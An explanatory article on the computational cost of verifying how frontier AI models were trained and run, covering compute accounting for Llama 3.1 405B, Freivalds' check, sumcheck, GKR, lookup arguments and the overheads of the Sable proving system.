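# The cost of verifying the training and inference of frontier AI models

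## What has to be verified, and how is the cost measured?

Verifying AI computation means checking someone else's claim about how they trained or ran an AI model. Some claims are commercial. A customer who pays for answers from a large model sees only the text that comes back, and the provider could serve a smaller model or a more coarsely rounded copy. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists such substitutions among the deviations that an outsider can hardly detect. Other claims are legal. The European Union's AI Act sets a training threshold of about 10^25 arithmetic operations for models with systemic risk, and *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) points out that enforcement relies on what developers report about themselves. Rival states that agreed to limit their AI development would probably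 want stronger evidence than that.

Some existing methods for producing such evidence would slow a training run by a few percent, while others take a thousand times as long as the computation they check.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) splits the problem by whether a party has declared its computing. For declared computing, an inspector needs to know that the party produced its models and outputs as claimed, and that the models, data and code have the properties the rules require, such as a passing score on a risk evaluation. For undeclared computing, the inspector needs an account of everything that known data centers did, plus some assurance that no hidden ones exist. The methods whose costs matter here mostly establish which model, data and code went into a declared computation. A risk evaluation is worth little without that, since a company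 could submit one model for testing and deploy another. But even a flawless check of a declared run cannot rule out an undeclared run elsewhere.

### One inference pass and one training step

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, using a large set of stored numbers called parameters or weights. During inference, the model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the list by matrices of weights, mixes in information from earlier tokens (attention) and applies simple non-linear functions. The last layer gives a score to every possible next token. The model picks one, appends it to the text and repeats. Each weight takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N operations per token.

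A training step begins with the same forward pass, run on a batch of text whose next tokens are known. The program compares the model's scores with the actual next tokens and computes the error as a single number, the loss. The backward pass then goes through the layers in reverse order to compute the gradient, which is how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. Each matrix multiplication in the forward pass requires two in the backward pass, one to compute the gradient for the weights and one to carry the error to the layer below. The backward pass therefore adds 4N operations per token, bringing the training total to about 6N.

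Finally, the optimizer adjusts every weight slightly to lower the loss. AdamW, a common optimizer, also keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient and one of its square. The update takes a handful of operations per weight regardless of how many tokens are in the batch, so it adds little to the operation count. To verify a step from the middle of a run by repeating it, a verifier needs those averages as well as the weights.

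The 2N and 6N rules leave out the part of the attention computation that grows with the square of the text's length. For the model described next, including that part raises the operation count by about 4% at 8,192 tokens and by about two thirds at 131,072.

### A documented run as the yardstick

Few developers publish enough about a large training run to allow any calculation, but Meta did for Llama 3.1 405B. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, 2024) reports that Meta trained the model on 15.6 trillion tokens, using 3.8×10^25 operations and up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips. The rule of thumb gives the same total: 6 × 405 billion parameters × 15.6 trillion tokens is 3.8×10^25 operations.

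Other quantities follow from the same paper. Each chip sustained about 400 trillion operations per second, 41% of its peak, so the cluster performed about 6.6×10^18 operations per second. At that rate, the run amounts to about 67 days of uninterrupted computing. A batch of 16 million tokens took about six seconds. Allowing for Meta's smaller early batches, the run had roughly 1.1 million steps. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite published cost estimates of $60 million to $120 million for a run of this class.

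The Llama Team counted 419 unexpected interruptions during one 54-day period of the run and attributed six to silent data corruption, where a chip returns a wrong result without any error message. An inspector who finds a mismatch in a training record therefore has to consider faulty hardware as well as fraud.

The largest training runs have outgrown Llama 3.1 since its release in July 2024. *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5×10^26 operations, or 13 times Llama 3.1's total. *AI Loops 101* (Parekh, 2026) cites a New York Times figure of nearly 10^27 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, about 26 times Llama 3.1's total. Any cost proportional to computation can be scaled up by these factors, but with some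 caution, because Llama 3.1 is a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only a fraction of its weights for each token, so the operation counts apply only to the weights in use.

### The vocabulary of checking

The prover is the party that ran the computation and must show that it did so as claimed. The verifier checks this, and may be a client, an auditor or an inspectorate.

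Most methods begin with a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes a large piece of data. The fingerprint is usually made with a hash function, which turns any input into a short string and makes it infeasible to find two inputs with the same string. A company that publishes the hash of its weights cannot later swap in different weights without detection.

If the prover hashes all the data at once, the verifier needs every other weight to check a single one against the hash. A Merkle tree avoids this. The prover hashes each item separately, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash is left, the root. To open one item, the prover supplies the item and the neighboring hash at each level, and the verifier recomputes the path up to the root. A tree over 405 billion weights has 39 levels, so with 32-byte hashes, opening one weight takes about 1.2 kilobytes.

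Soundness error is the greatest probability that a false claim passes the check. It can be very small for a cryptographic proof. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), which describes a system for proving language-model inference, derives a bound of 2^-103, or about one in 10^31. The error can be much larger for checks by sampling. An inspector who repeats a random one percent of training steps will miss a single falsified step 99 times out of 100.

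A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement it proves. Companies treat their weights and methods as trade secrets, and states may treat them as military secrets, so a prover may refuse to be checked without this property. Zero knowledge is separate from soundness, because a proof that is impossible to fake can still leak the model.

### Three ways to check, and what each takes on trust

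In a cryptographic proof, the prover rewrites the computation as a very large set of equations, commits to the intermediate values, and answers random challenges that it could not answer if it had computed something else. The verifier does not need the weights or a large computer. It must trust that certain mathematical problems are hard, such as finding two inputs with the same hash, and that the checking software has no flaws. The proof ties an output only to a fingerprint of the model, so the verifier also needs independent evidence that the fingerprint belongs to the model that was tested or licensed.

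Re-execution is simpler. The verifier repeats a recorded part of the computation on a machine it trusts and compares the results. This requires no new mathematics, but the machine must hold the weights, data and settings, which shifts much of the burden of trust onto the prover. Baker and colleagues suggest using small clusters that both sides can physically secure. Alternatively, several providers can run the same job and a referee can settle any disagreement. Xia and colleagues note that one honest provider is then enough. Re-execution in either form depends on two machines producing the same outputs from the same inputs, which ordinary GPU software does not guarantee.

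In attestation, a chip holding a secret key signs a statement about the software and configuration it is running, and the verifier checks the signature. The verifier has to trust the chip's designer, its manufacturer and everyone who has handled the key, and believe that nobody has extracted the key or altered the chip. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues regard this as a liability when states verify each other, since a handful of vendors own the designs. Baker and colleagues are more hopeful and think features built into chips could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, though they list untrusted suppliers among the severe unsolved problems.

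### Measures of cost

The overhead multiple is the computing time spent on verification divided by the computing time of the work being verified. Checking the whole Llama run with a method whose multiple is 50 would take about nine years on the original cluster. Finishing in 67 days would require about 820,000 chips.

Another measure is the percentage by which verification slows the run itself. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that their proposed design would slow a run at the scale of Llama 3.1 405B by 2–10%, or one to seven days, mostly from making the arithmetic repeatable and partly from hashing intermediate results during training. The estimate excludes the work of proving the steps that an auditor later picks out, so it shouldn't be compared directly with a multiple of 50, but the two can be combined. If a method slows the run by a fraction s, and the verifier checks a fraction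 f of the steps at a multiple m, the extra computing is roughly s + f × m. With a slowdown of 5% and one step in a thousand checked at a multiple of 50, the total is 10%.

To compare models of different sizes, researchers divide the proving time by the number of parameters and the number of tokens, and give the result in picoseconds (trillionths of a second). An H100 working at the speed of the Llama run needs about 0.005 picoseconds per parameter per token for a plain forward pass, which is a rough floor to compare proving times against. The measure suits dense models better than mixtures of experts, where a proof may have to cover weights that a given token never uses.

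Memory can determine whether a proof is possible. When Xia and colleagues tried to prove a fine-tuning step (a small further round of training) for a model with 13 billion parameters, the job ran out of memory on a 40-gigabyte chip but finished on an 80-gigabyte one.

Proof size and checking time are burdens on the verifier rather than the prover. Solberg's proof for a 4,096-token sequence takes up 135 mebibytes, and one processor core needs 19 seconds to check it. That would be acceptable for an auditor but not for somebody using a chatbot on a phone.

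Another measure is the delay before a verdict, which more machines working in parallel can shorten without reducing the cost of the proof. Delay matters more as clusters grow, because training finishes sooner. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known data center has the capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips. If it ran as efficiently per chip as Meta's cluster did, it could perform 10^25 operations in under five hours, so a verdict that took a week would arrive after a training run of that size had finished.

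### Why the baseline matters

An overhead multiple depends on the baseline, which is easy to choose favorably. Solberg reports that a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens on the project's own serving engine, which runs the model in the exact whole-number arithmetic that the proof requires. The factor is about 90 when the baseline is SGLang, a standard engine, running the model in 8-bit arithmetic. The table gives the figures for one proof, which took 92.5 seconds for a model of 32 billion parameters and a sequence of 4,096 tokens, of which the model generated the last 16.

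| Baseline | Time | Overhead multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Solberg's own engine, reading the prompt and generating 16 tokens | 1.86 s | 50 |
| SGLang in 8-bit arithmetic, the same work | about 1.06 s | about 90 |
| SGLang in 8-bit arithmetic, reading 4,096 tokens only | 0.46 s | about 200 |

The last row follows from Solberg's timings and is arguably the fairest guide to chip time on a busy server. Generating tokens one at a time for one user leaves most of a chip idle, so commercial services handle many users together. On a similar model, Solberg's engine produces 27 tokens per second for one request and 412 for a batch of 32. A single-user baseline therefore makes the proof's overhead look smaller, because the original computation uses more chip time per token than it would in a batch.

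A slow baseline can mislead even more. For a mixture-of-experts model, Solberg measures a multiple of only 17 at the same sequence length, and explains that the engine is unusually slow at generating tokens with that model. The multiple is 41 when measured against reading the prompt alone.

These ratios also exclude one-time work. Solberg's timings leave out the commitment to the weights, which the prover computes once per model, and about 24 minutes of compiling code on each new machine. A service that answers millions of requests can ignore both, but an inspectorate that wants a single proof from an unfamiliar cluster would have to count them.

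## How can a large matrix multiplication be checked without repeating it?

Matrix multiplications make up nearly all the arithmetic in training and inference, so verifying AI computation efficiently requires an efficient way to check them. The schoolbook method of multiplying two n×n matrices takes n³ multiplications, because each of the n² entries in the result is a sum of n products. A verifier who accepts a tiny chance of error can check the result with much less computation than repeating the multiplication would take.

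### Freivalds' check

In 1979 Rūsiņš Freivalds described a simple test for checking a claim that AB = C, where A, B and C are n × n matrices. The verifier picks a random vector r (a column of n numbers) and compares A(Br) with Cr. This requires three matrix-vector products, each taking n² multiplications, for a total of 3n². The verifier never has to compute the full product AB, because it multiplies r by B first and then multiplies the result by A.

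Freivalds' check saves a lot of computation at the scale of a language model. Qwen2.5-32B, a model whose inference Solberg proved, has 64 layers. For a 4,096-token text, each layer multiplies a 4,096×5,120 matrix by a 5,120×27,648 matrix of weights, among other products. Computing that product takes about 580 billion multiplications, while checking it takes 276 million, about 2,100 times fewer.

The error probability is easiest to work out in modular arithmetic, which proof systems already use. The numbers are the integers from 0 to p − 1 for some prime p, and any result outside that range wraps around, so 5 + 4 = 2 modulo 7. Because p is prime, division by any number except zero is possible, which makes this system a finite field.

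Suppose the claimed C is wrong. Then some row of D = AB − C has a non-zero entry, say in column j. The check misses the error only if Dr = 0, which requires that row's product with r to be zero. Whatever the other entries of r are, exactly one value of the j-th entry makes this happen. The verifier chose that entry at random from p values, so a wrong product passes with probability at most 1/p. A correct product always passes. With p near 2^61, the probability of missing an error is below one in 10^18. If r contains only random zeros and ones, that probability can be as high as one half, and the verifier needs 60 repetitions for a similar guarantee.

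A small example modulo 7 shows the check accepting a correct product and rejecting a wrong one. Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (2, 1) and (1, 3). The true product has the rows (4, 7) and (10, 15), which are (4, 0) and (3, 1) modulo 7. The verifier draws r = (2, 5). Then Br = (9, 17) = (2, 3), and A(Br) = (8, 18) = (1, 4). The correct C gives Cr = (8, 11) = (1, 4), which matches. If the prover instead claims that the second row of C is (3, 2), then Cr = (8, 16) = (1, 2), and the verifier rejects. The check misses this error only if the second entry of r is zero, which is true of one vector in seven.

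Freivalds' check requires no work from the prover beyond computing the product, but the verifier needs A, B and C in full. In a neural network, A usually holds the intermediate values from one layer and C feeds the next operation, so the prover would have to send all of these values to the verifier. For the Qwen product above, C has 113 million entries, or 7.2 billion over the 64 layers, and this is only one of several products in each layer. The verifier would also need the secret weights. Avoiding this data transfer requires a different representation of the matrices.

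### Turning a matrix into a polynomial

The multilinear extension of a matrix is a polynomial that reproduces the entries of the matrix at certain points and also has values everywhere else. For a 2×2 matrix with rows and columns numbered 0 and 1, it is

a(x, y) = A₀₀(1 − x)(1 − y) + A₀₁(1 − x)y + A₁₀x(1 − y) + A₁₁xy

At x = 0 and y = 1, three of the four terms vanish and the polynomial equals A₀₁. For the example matrix A, with entries 1, 2, 3 and 4, the polynomial is a(x, y) = 1 + 2x + y. It can also be evaluated at numbers other than 0 and 1. For example, a(3, 2) = 9, which is a weighted sum of all four entries.

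Larger matrices work the same way, with row and column numbers written in binary and one variable for each binary digit. An 8,192-by-8,192 matrix has 13 variables for the row and 13 for the column. A matrix whose dimensions are not powers of two is padded with zeros until they are. "Multilinear" means that no variable appears with a power higher than one. Exactly one such polynomial matches a given matrix.

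Extensions are useful because changing a single matrix entry changes the extension's value at most points. If someone changes the entry 4 to 5, the polynomial gains the term xy, and the old and new versions agree only where x or y is zero. Modulo 101, that is 201 of 10,201 points, or about 2%. In general, two different polynomials of total degree D agree on at most a fraction D/p of all points (the Schwartz–Zippel lemma). This fraction is negligible in a large field, so the verifier can compare two enormous matrices by evaluating both extensions at the same random point. Freivalds' check similarly compares random combinations of entries.

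### Sumcheck, round by round

Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan published the sumcheck protocol in 1992. It lets a prover convince a verifier of the value of a sum

H = Σ g(x₁, …, x_v), taken over all combinations of zeros and ones,

where g is a polynomial of low degree. The sum has 2^v terms, but the verifier only evaluates g at a single point.

Each entry of a matrix product is a sum of this kind. For example, the row (1, 2, 3, 4) and the column (1, 3, 2, 5) give the entry 1 + 6 + 6 + 20 = 33, working modulo 101. The four positions have the binary labels 00, 01, 10 and 11, so the row's extension is a(x, y) = 1 + 2x + y, as before, and the column's is b(x, y) = 1 + x + 2y + xy. The prover claims that the products a(x, y)·b(x, y) at the four binary points add up to 33.

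In round 1, the prover keeps x as a variable X, adds up the terms for y = 0 and y = 1, and sends the resulting polynomial, 7 + 13X + 6X². The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1, which are 7 and 26, add up to 33. It then draws a random number, say 3, and computes the polynomial's value there, which is 7 + 39 + 54 = 100. This reduces the original claim about four terms to a claim about two, namely that a(3, y)·b(3, y) adds up to 100 over y = 0 and y = 1.

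In round 2, the prover sends a(3, X)·b(3, X) = (7 + X)(4 + 5X) = 28 + 39X + 5X². Its values at 0 and 1 are 28 and 72, which add up to 100, as required. The verifier draws another random number, say 2, and evaluates the polynomial there to get 28 + 78 + 20 = 126, or 25 modulo 101. No sum is left to check, so the verifier computes a(3, 2) = 9 and b(3, 2) = 14 itself, multiplies them to get the same value, and accepts.

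If the prover instead claims 34, the honest polynomial fails the first check because its values add up to 33. The prover has to send a different polynomial, such as 7 + 14X + 6X². This differs from the honest one by X, which is zero only at X = 0. At the verifier's random point 3, the false polynomial gives 103, which is 2 modulo 101, and the honest one gives 100. The prover then has to defend the false value 2 in round 2 with another false polynomial, until the verifier computes the last value directly.

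Two different polynomials of degree d in one variable agree at no more than d points, because their difference has at most d roots. A false claim therefore turns into a true one with probability at most d/p in any given round, and at most vd/p over v rounds, which is the soundness bound. In the example this is 4/101, which is too high to be useful in practice, but real systems use much larger fields. Solberg draws these challenges from a field of about 2^124 elements. The sum behind one entry of the Qwen product above has 5,120 terms, padded with zeros to 2^13, so there are 13 rounds with polynomials of degree 2, and the error is below 2^-119.

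The prover also sends little data. Each round requires a polynomial of degree 2, which can be specified with three numbers, so 13 rounds require 39 numbers, or about 620 bytes in Solberg's field. The prover's work halves each round, because every challenge fixes one variable and halves the number of remaining terms. All the rounds together therefore take about twice as much work as the first.

The prover must send its polynomial before it learns the challenge. A prover who knew that the first challenge would be 3 could send 48 + 33X + 6X². Modulo 101, this polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add up to the false total of 34, but its value at 3 is 100, which is correct. The prover could then answer the remaining challenges honestly and pass every check.

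Most practical systems nevertheless replace the live verifier with the Fiat–Shamir transform, which derives each challenge by hashing everything the prover has sent so far. A cheating prover can then try many messages in private and look for one with a favorable hash. This is one reason for the large fields. An error probability of 2^-45 is low enough when the prover gets one attempt in front of a live verifier, but not when it can make trillions of attempts.

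### Thaler's protocol for matrix products

A matrix product has n² entries, and running a separate sumcheck for each would save the prover nothing. Thaler (2013), in *Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation*, showed that one sumcheck is enough for all of them. If a, b and c are the extensions of A, B and C, and C = AB, then

c(x, y) = Σ a(x, k)·b(k, y), taken over all binary labels k.

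At binary values of x and y, this equation is the definition of a matrix product. Both sides are multilinear in x and y, and only one multilinear polynomial has these values at the binary points, so the two sides agree everywhere. For example, with the 2×2 matrices from Freivalds' check, the extension of the true product at x = 2 and y = 3 is 2 modulo 7. On the right side, k = 0 gives 5 × 6 and k = 1 gives 6 × 0, for a total of 30, which is also 2 modulo 7.

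The prover sends C, and the verifier evaluates the extension of C at a random point (r, s). The two parties then run a sumcheck on Σ a(r, k)·b(k, s) to confirm that value. At the end, the verifier needs one value of a and one of b, which it can compute from the input matrices.

The prover's extra work is small because the random point combines all the entries of C into one value. Fixing x = r combines the rows of A into a single row, with one multiplication per entry of A. Fixing y = s combines the columns of B into a single column, with one multiplication per entry of B. The prover then runs sumcheck on the product of that row and column, which takes work proportional to their length. If computing C takes time T, the prover needs T plus a constant multiple of n². It can compute C with any algorithm, because the proof concerns only the result.

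Thaler measured this on a workstation. Multiplying two 2,048×2,048 matrices took 18.23 seconds, and computing the proof messages took another 0.13 seconds, an overhead of 0.7%. For 1,024×1,024 matrices, the times were 2.17 and 0.03 seconds. Doubling the dimension made the multiplication take about eight times as long and the proof about four times as long, as expected from n³ and n² scaling. The verifier needed 2.89 seconds for the larger case, a modest saving compared with repeating the multiplication, though the saving grows with the size of the matrices.

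These percentages make the method look somewhat better than it is. Thaler compared the proof with a plain sequential program that performed about half a billion multiplications and additions per second. An H100 in Meta's Llama run performed about 400,000 times as many per second, but chips of this type speed up ordinary matrix products far more than the modular arithmetic of a proof. Even in Thaler's experiment, the multiplication itself took 73.65 seconds modulo 2^61 − 1, four times as long as with ordinary integers.

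The saving also depends on the shape of the matrices. If A has m rows and B has n columns, the extra multiplications are roughly 1/m + 1/n of those in the product itself. For the Qwen example, with 4,096 rows and 27,648 columns, that is about 0.03%. But a model generating one token for one user multiplies a single row by each weight matrix, so m = 1, and combining the columns of B takes as many multiplications as the product. The protocol therefore saves work only when a proof covers many tokens. Solberg's prover waits until the reply is complete and then proves one forward pass over the whole text. A single pass gives the same results as generating token by token because each token's values depend only on the tokens before it.

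### Chaining the claims through a network

In the protocol described so far, the prover sends C. In a neural network, it doesn't need to send any of the intermediate matrices, because a sumcheck that starts with a claim about one value of a matrix's extension ends with claims of the same kind about the two matrices that were multiplied.

Two layers without non-linear functions compute H = XV and Y = HW, where X is the input and V and W are weights. The verifier knows the claimed output Y and evaluates its extension at a random point (r, s). One sumcheck reduces the claim about Y to a claim about H at (r, t) and a claim about W at (t, s), where t consists of the challenges from that sumcheck. The verifier does not need to see H, because a second sumcheck, on H = XV, reduces the claim about H to claims about X and V. The verifier knows X and evaluates its extension directly. It does not have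 V and W, so it checks the claims about them using a commitment to the weights, which the prover opens at the required points.

This is a special case of the GKR protocol, which Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum published in 2008. GKR applies to any computation written as layers of addition and multiplication gates, where each gate takes two values from the layer before it. Let V_i be the extension of the gate values in layer i, with layer 1 as the output. Then

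V_i(z) = Σ eq(z, q)·[add(q, u, w)·(V_{i+1}(u) + V_{i+1}(w)) + mult(q, u, w)·V_{i+1}(u)·V_{i+1}(w)]

The sum runs over all binary labels q, u and w. The function eq picks out the gate with label z. The functions add and mult describe the wiring. The value of add(q, u, w) is 1 if gate q adds the outputs of gates u and w, and 0 otherwise, and mult is defined the same way for multiplication. Because these functions are polynomials, sumcheck can reduce a claim about one layer to a claim about the next layer toward the input.

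The sumcheck ends with two claims about the same layer, which give the values of V_{i+1} at points u and w. If each claim led to two more, the number of claims would double at every layer. To merge them, the prover sends the values of V_{i+1} along the line through u and w, as a polynomial in one variable. The verifier checks that this polynomial gives the two claimed values, then picks a random point on the line and carries forward only the claim at that point. Transformers also need this merging, because attention multiplies queries by keys, and both come from the same activations.

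For a circuit with d layers and S gates, the messages contain roughly d × log S numbers in total. The prover's running time was the main obstacle for years. According to Thaler, a naive prover needs time proportional to S³. Cormode, Mitzenmacher and Thaler had reduced this to S × log S, and the 2013 paper removed the log S factor for circuits with regular wiring. In a test on 512×512 matrices, the older prover took over two and a half hours and the new one took 38 seconds. Evaluating the circuit without a proof took 6 seconds.

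But 38 seconds is still about 25 times as long as an ordinary program takes to multiply the same matrices, because the general protocol accounts for each of the n³ multiplication gates. It may also have to store all their values. Thaler's matrix protocol does neither, so a prover for neural networks should treat a whole matrix product as one step in the chain rather than break it into gates.

Real networks also contain functions that are neither additions nor multiplications, such as the exponentials in attention and the square roots in normalization. *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids them by changing the model. It replaces the softmax and activation functions with polynomials and supplies the normalization factors as public inputs. GKR can then prove the remaining additions and multiplications block by block. This change weakens the proof,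 which shows that the output follows from the committed weights and the supplied factors, but not that the factors are correct or that the altered model is as accurate as the original. Most systems for large language models instead keep the non-linear functions and prove them with lookup arguments, which show that each input-output pair appears in a fixed table.

### Rounded arithmetic

All these protocols test whether two numbers are exactly equal. Ordinary AI computation rounds after almost every operation, and the rounding errors depend on the order in which a chip adds the numbers. An honest prover would fail the check if its sum differed from the exact one in even the last digit.

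Simply allowing a margin does not work in a finite field, because arithmetic there does not keep close values close. Modulo 101, half of 34 is 17 but half of 33 is 67, so two claims that differ by 1 can be far apart one step later. The soundness argument also counts only the points where polynomials are exactly equal.

One solution is to make rounding part of the exact computation. Chen, Cheon and colleagues (2019), in *Verifiable Computing for Approximate Computation*, pointed out that earlier systems could prove 1.11 × 2.22 = 2.4642 but not that the product rounds to 2.46, so the numbers grew longer with every multiplication. They expressed rounding as a small arithmetic circuit that GKR can handle. Many later systems likewise prove an integer model, a version of the network rewritten in whole numbers with fixed rules for rounding. The prover must then run that version, and its designers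 must make sure that no sum wraps around. In the sumcheck example, the claims 33 and 134 are the same number modulo 101, so a prover could pass off one as the other. Solberg notes that a sum of 2^15 products of 8-bit integers can reach 2^29, which leaves little room in a field with about 2^31 elements.

*Sum-check protocol for approximate computations* (Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues, 2025) instead adapts the protocol to rounded real or complex numbers. The verifier accepts a round if the two sides of that round's equation agree to within a tolerance δ, which halves from one round to the next. If the prover's claimed sum is wrong by more than a chosen amount Δ, the verifier should reject it with high probability.

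Counting roots no longer suffices for the proof, since two polynomials can be close at many points without being equal at any. Bitan and colleagues use results from approximation theory that limit how much of a line or circle a polynomial can be nearly zero on if it is large elsewhere. For v variables, degree d and a set of N possible challenges, they obtain a soundness error of at most

vd/N + 2^v·((v + 1)δ/Δ)^(1/c)

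where c is about 2d for complex numbers and 3d for real ones. The first term corresponds to the classical bound. The second reflects an attack that exact sumcheck rules out, in which a cheating prover makes a large error a little smaller in every round until it fits within the tolerance.

Under this bound, a soundness error of one half for a sum of 2^30 products requires a tolerance 2^111 times smaller than the error the verifier wants to catch. A soundness error of 2^-30 takes 227 bits of precision instead of 111. A standard 64-bit floating-point number has 53 bits, and the formats used in AI have far fewer. An honest prover has to know the sum to within the tolerance, so it cannot just submit a GPU's rounded result. It has to carry out the sumcheck in much more precise arithmetic, although it can build this from the chip's ordinary floating-point instructions.

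Replacing the live verifier with Fiat–Shamir makes cheating easier, because the prover can retry each round until it makes a little progress. Bitan and colleagues show that for complex numbers and r rounds, an overall error of ε corresponds to an error of about ε^(2/r) per round. With 30 rounds and an overall error of 2^-30, the error per round is about one in four, so the prover would need only a few attempts at each. The protocol would need still more precision to be safe without a live verifier.

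The main gap for neural networks is that nobody has shown how to chain the approximate version. Bitan and colleagues leave its use inside GKR to future work. They explain that this is hard because a polynomial in many variables can be tiny on most of its domain and large elsewhere, so its value at a random point is weak evidence of its overall size. They also lack a matching commitment scheme, and their worked application is a single inner product between data sets held at two hospitals. Even with a complete protocol, we would not know how far a dishonest prover could shift the final output by pushing every permitted rounding error in the same direction. For now, a proof of a whole model has to use exact arithmetic.

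### The overhead these counts predict

Proving the matrix products seems to add very little computation, at least in exact arithmetic. For the Qwen product, the proof increases the number of multiplications by 0.03%. Even if each extra multiplication took 100 times as long as one in the model, the overhead would be about 3%.

Measured proving times are much higher than this. Xia and colleagues describe provers as several orders of magnitude slower than the computation they prove. *Speeding Up Sum-Check Proving* (Dao, DeStefano and colleagues, 2026) calls the prover's sumcheck work a concrete bottleneck in modern proof systems. Solberg uses Thaler's protocol for the matrix products, but a proof still takes 41 to 50 times as long as the inference. By the counts above, the matrix products should account for only a small part of that time.

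## Why does proving a model still cost far more than running it?

Most of the proving time goes into work other than the matrix products. A language model also rounds numbers, normalizes them and takes exponentials, and the prover must account for each result. The prover must also commit to the values it relies on, using arithmetic that AI chips do slowly. For a long text, those values do not fit in a chip's memory.

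For Qwen2.5-32B's inference on a 16,384-token text, a proof from Sable, Solberg's proving system, covers about 6×10^11 committed values and 7×10^11 table lookups. The model itself performs about 6×10^14 multiplications, or roughly 800 per lookup. The proof takes 41 times as long as the inference, so if we divide all the proving time among the lookups, each one takes as long as more than 30,000 of the model's multiplications.

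### Lookup arguments

Sumcheck cannot handle some functions, such as the exponentials in softmax (the step that turns attention scores into weights that add up to one). Lookup arguments handle these functions by checking each input-output pair against a fixed table.

Sable does this with LogUp, a lookup argument that Haböck published in 2022. Suppose the computation uses the numbers a₁ to a_N, all of which should be in the table, and uses the table entry v a total of m(v) times. Then

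Σ 1/(Z − a_i) = Σ m(v)/(Z − v)

where the left side runs over the lookups and the right side over the table. If the table contains 1, 4 and 9 and the computation looks up 4, 9 and 4, both sides equal 2/(Z − 4) + 1/(Z − 9). If it uses 5 instead of one of the 4s, the left side contains 1/(Z − 5), and no choice of counts on the right can match that. The prover commits to its values and counts, and only then does the verifier draw a random Z at which to compare the two sides. For input-output pairs, the verifier also draws a random β, and each pair (x, y) becomes the single number x + βy.

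The prover adds the fractions in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on up a tree, and proves each level with GKR. Each lookup is one fraction at the bottom of the tree, so the prover's work grows with the number of lookups.

The equation is unsafe if there are too many lookups. In a field with p elements, p copies of a forbidden value a add up to p/(Z − a), which is zero, so the equation doesn't detect them. The 16,384-token proof has over 300 times as many lookups as Sable's field has elements, so Solberg splits the lookups into 726 groups, each with its own counts.

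Rounding also uses lookups. To prove that 1,003 divided by 16 rounds to 63, the prover shows that 1,003 + 8 − 16×63 = 3 is in a table of the numbers from 0 to 15. A claim of 62 would give 19 and a claim of 64 would give −13, and neither is in the table. Another lookup limits the size of the result so that it cannot wrap around. A typical rounding in Sable requires one committed value and two lookups. The model rounds after every matrix product because the next product needs 8-bit inputs.

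Softmax work grows fastest as the number of tokens increases. It takes one exponential for each pairing of a token with itself or an earlier token, in each of the model's 40 attention heads and 64 layers. By this count, softmax accounts for about a fifth of Sable's lookups at 4,096 tokens and nearly half at 16,384.

### Committing to the weights and the trace

A sumcheck ends with a claim about the value of a matrix's extension at a random point, and that value depends on every entry in the matrix. With a plain Merkle tree, the prover can only open individual entries, so it needs a commitment that lets it prove the extension's value at that point.

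Sable's prover has to encode, hash and fold every committed value. It first encodes the data with a Reed–Solomon code, treating a column of up to 2^23 values as the coefficients of a polynomial and evaluating the polynomial at twice as many points. Two different columns then give results that differ at more than half of the points, so even a single changed value shows up in a random sample. The prover hashes the encoded column into a Merkle tree. To open the commitment at a random point, it folds the encoded values, repeatedly combining them in pairs with a new random challenge each time, until 32 numbers remain. The verifier checks the folding at 153 random positions.

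The prover commits to the weights only once per model, but each proof still has to open that commitment. By Solberg's counts, weights make up 29% of the committed values for a 4,096-token proof and 5% for a 16,384-token one.

Each opening also reveals some of the encoded weights, because Sable is not zero-knowledge. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal enough to reconstruct the whole model. Sable does not yet have the additional masking needed to prevent this.

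Other systems commit to data by computing a weighted sum of millions of points on an elliptic curve. Xia and colleagues compared this approach with hash-based commitments on a single transformer block. The hash-based proof took 9.3 seconds, compared with 13.5 to 14.2 seconds for the elliptic-curve proofs, but it was about seven times as large. It also used a smaller field, so the commitment scheme may not explain the whole difference in time.

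### Arithmetic that AI chips do slowly

AI chips are fast because they have special units for multiplying matrices of 8-bit or 16-bit numbers. The field elements in a proof are 31 to about 256 bits long, and each product needs an extra step to bring it back into the field. According to Xia and colleagues, GPU provers run almost entirely on the chip's general integer circuits and until very recently left the matrix units idle.

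Random challenges make this worse because they come from a large field. Each challenge in Sable's sumchecks consists of four 31-bit numbers, so multiplying two challenges takes 16 ordinary multiplications plus the reductions. Combining a challenge with the data produces values that are just as large. Solberg measured 371 billion multiplications of these four-number values per second on an Nvidia RTX PRO 6000. Solberg's inference timings imply that the same chip performs about 100 trillion 8-bit multiplications per second when the model reads a prompt, or 270 times as many.

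### Traces larger than the machine

The trace is the set of all intermediate values in a computation. For 16,384 tokens it takes up several terabytes, while the GPU has 96 gigabytes of memory. The prover has to commit to every layer before it learns the lookup challenge Z, so it cannot finish proving one layer before moving to the next. By the time the prover learns Z, the GPU has already discarded the values from the first layers.

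Sable keeps only the values that pass from one layer to the next and recomputes the others when needed. It computes each layer three times, once to commit to its values, once to prove them, and once to answer the verifier's queries. An earlier version needed two more passes, and removing them cut proving time by 8–12%. The 16,384-token proof still uses 72 gibibytes of GPU memory and 175 gibibytes of the host computer's memory. In a test with only four layers, Sable ran out of GPU memory on a sequence of about 32,000 tokens.

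### Where Sable's time goes

In Solberg's profile of the final prover, the main proving pass takes about 64% of the time per layer. Making the commitments and the final openings each take about half of the rest.

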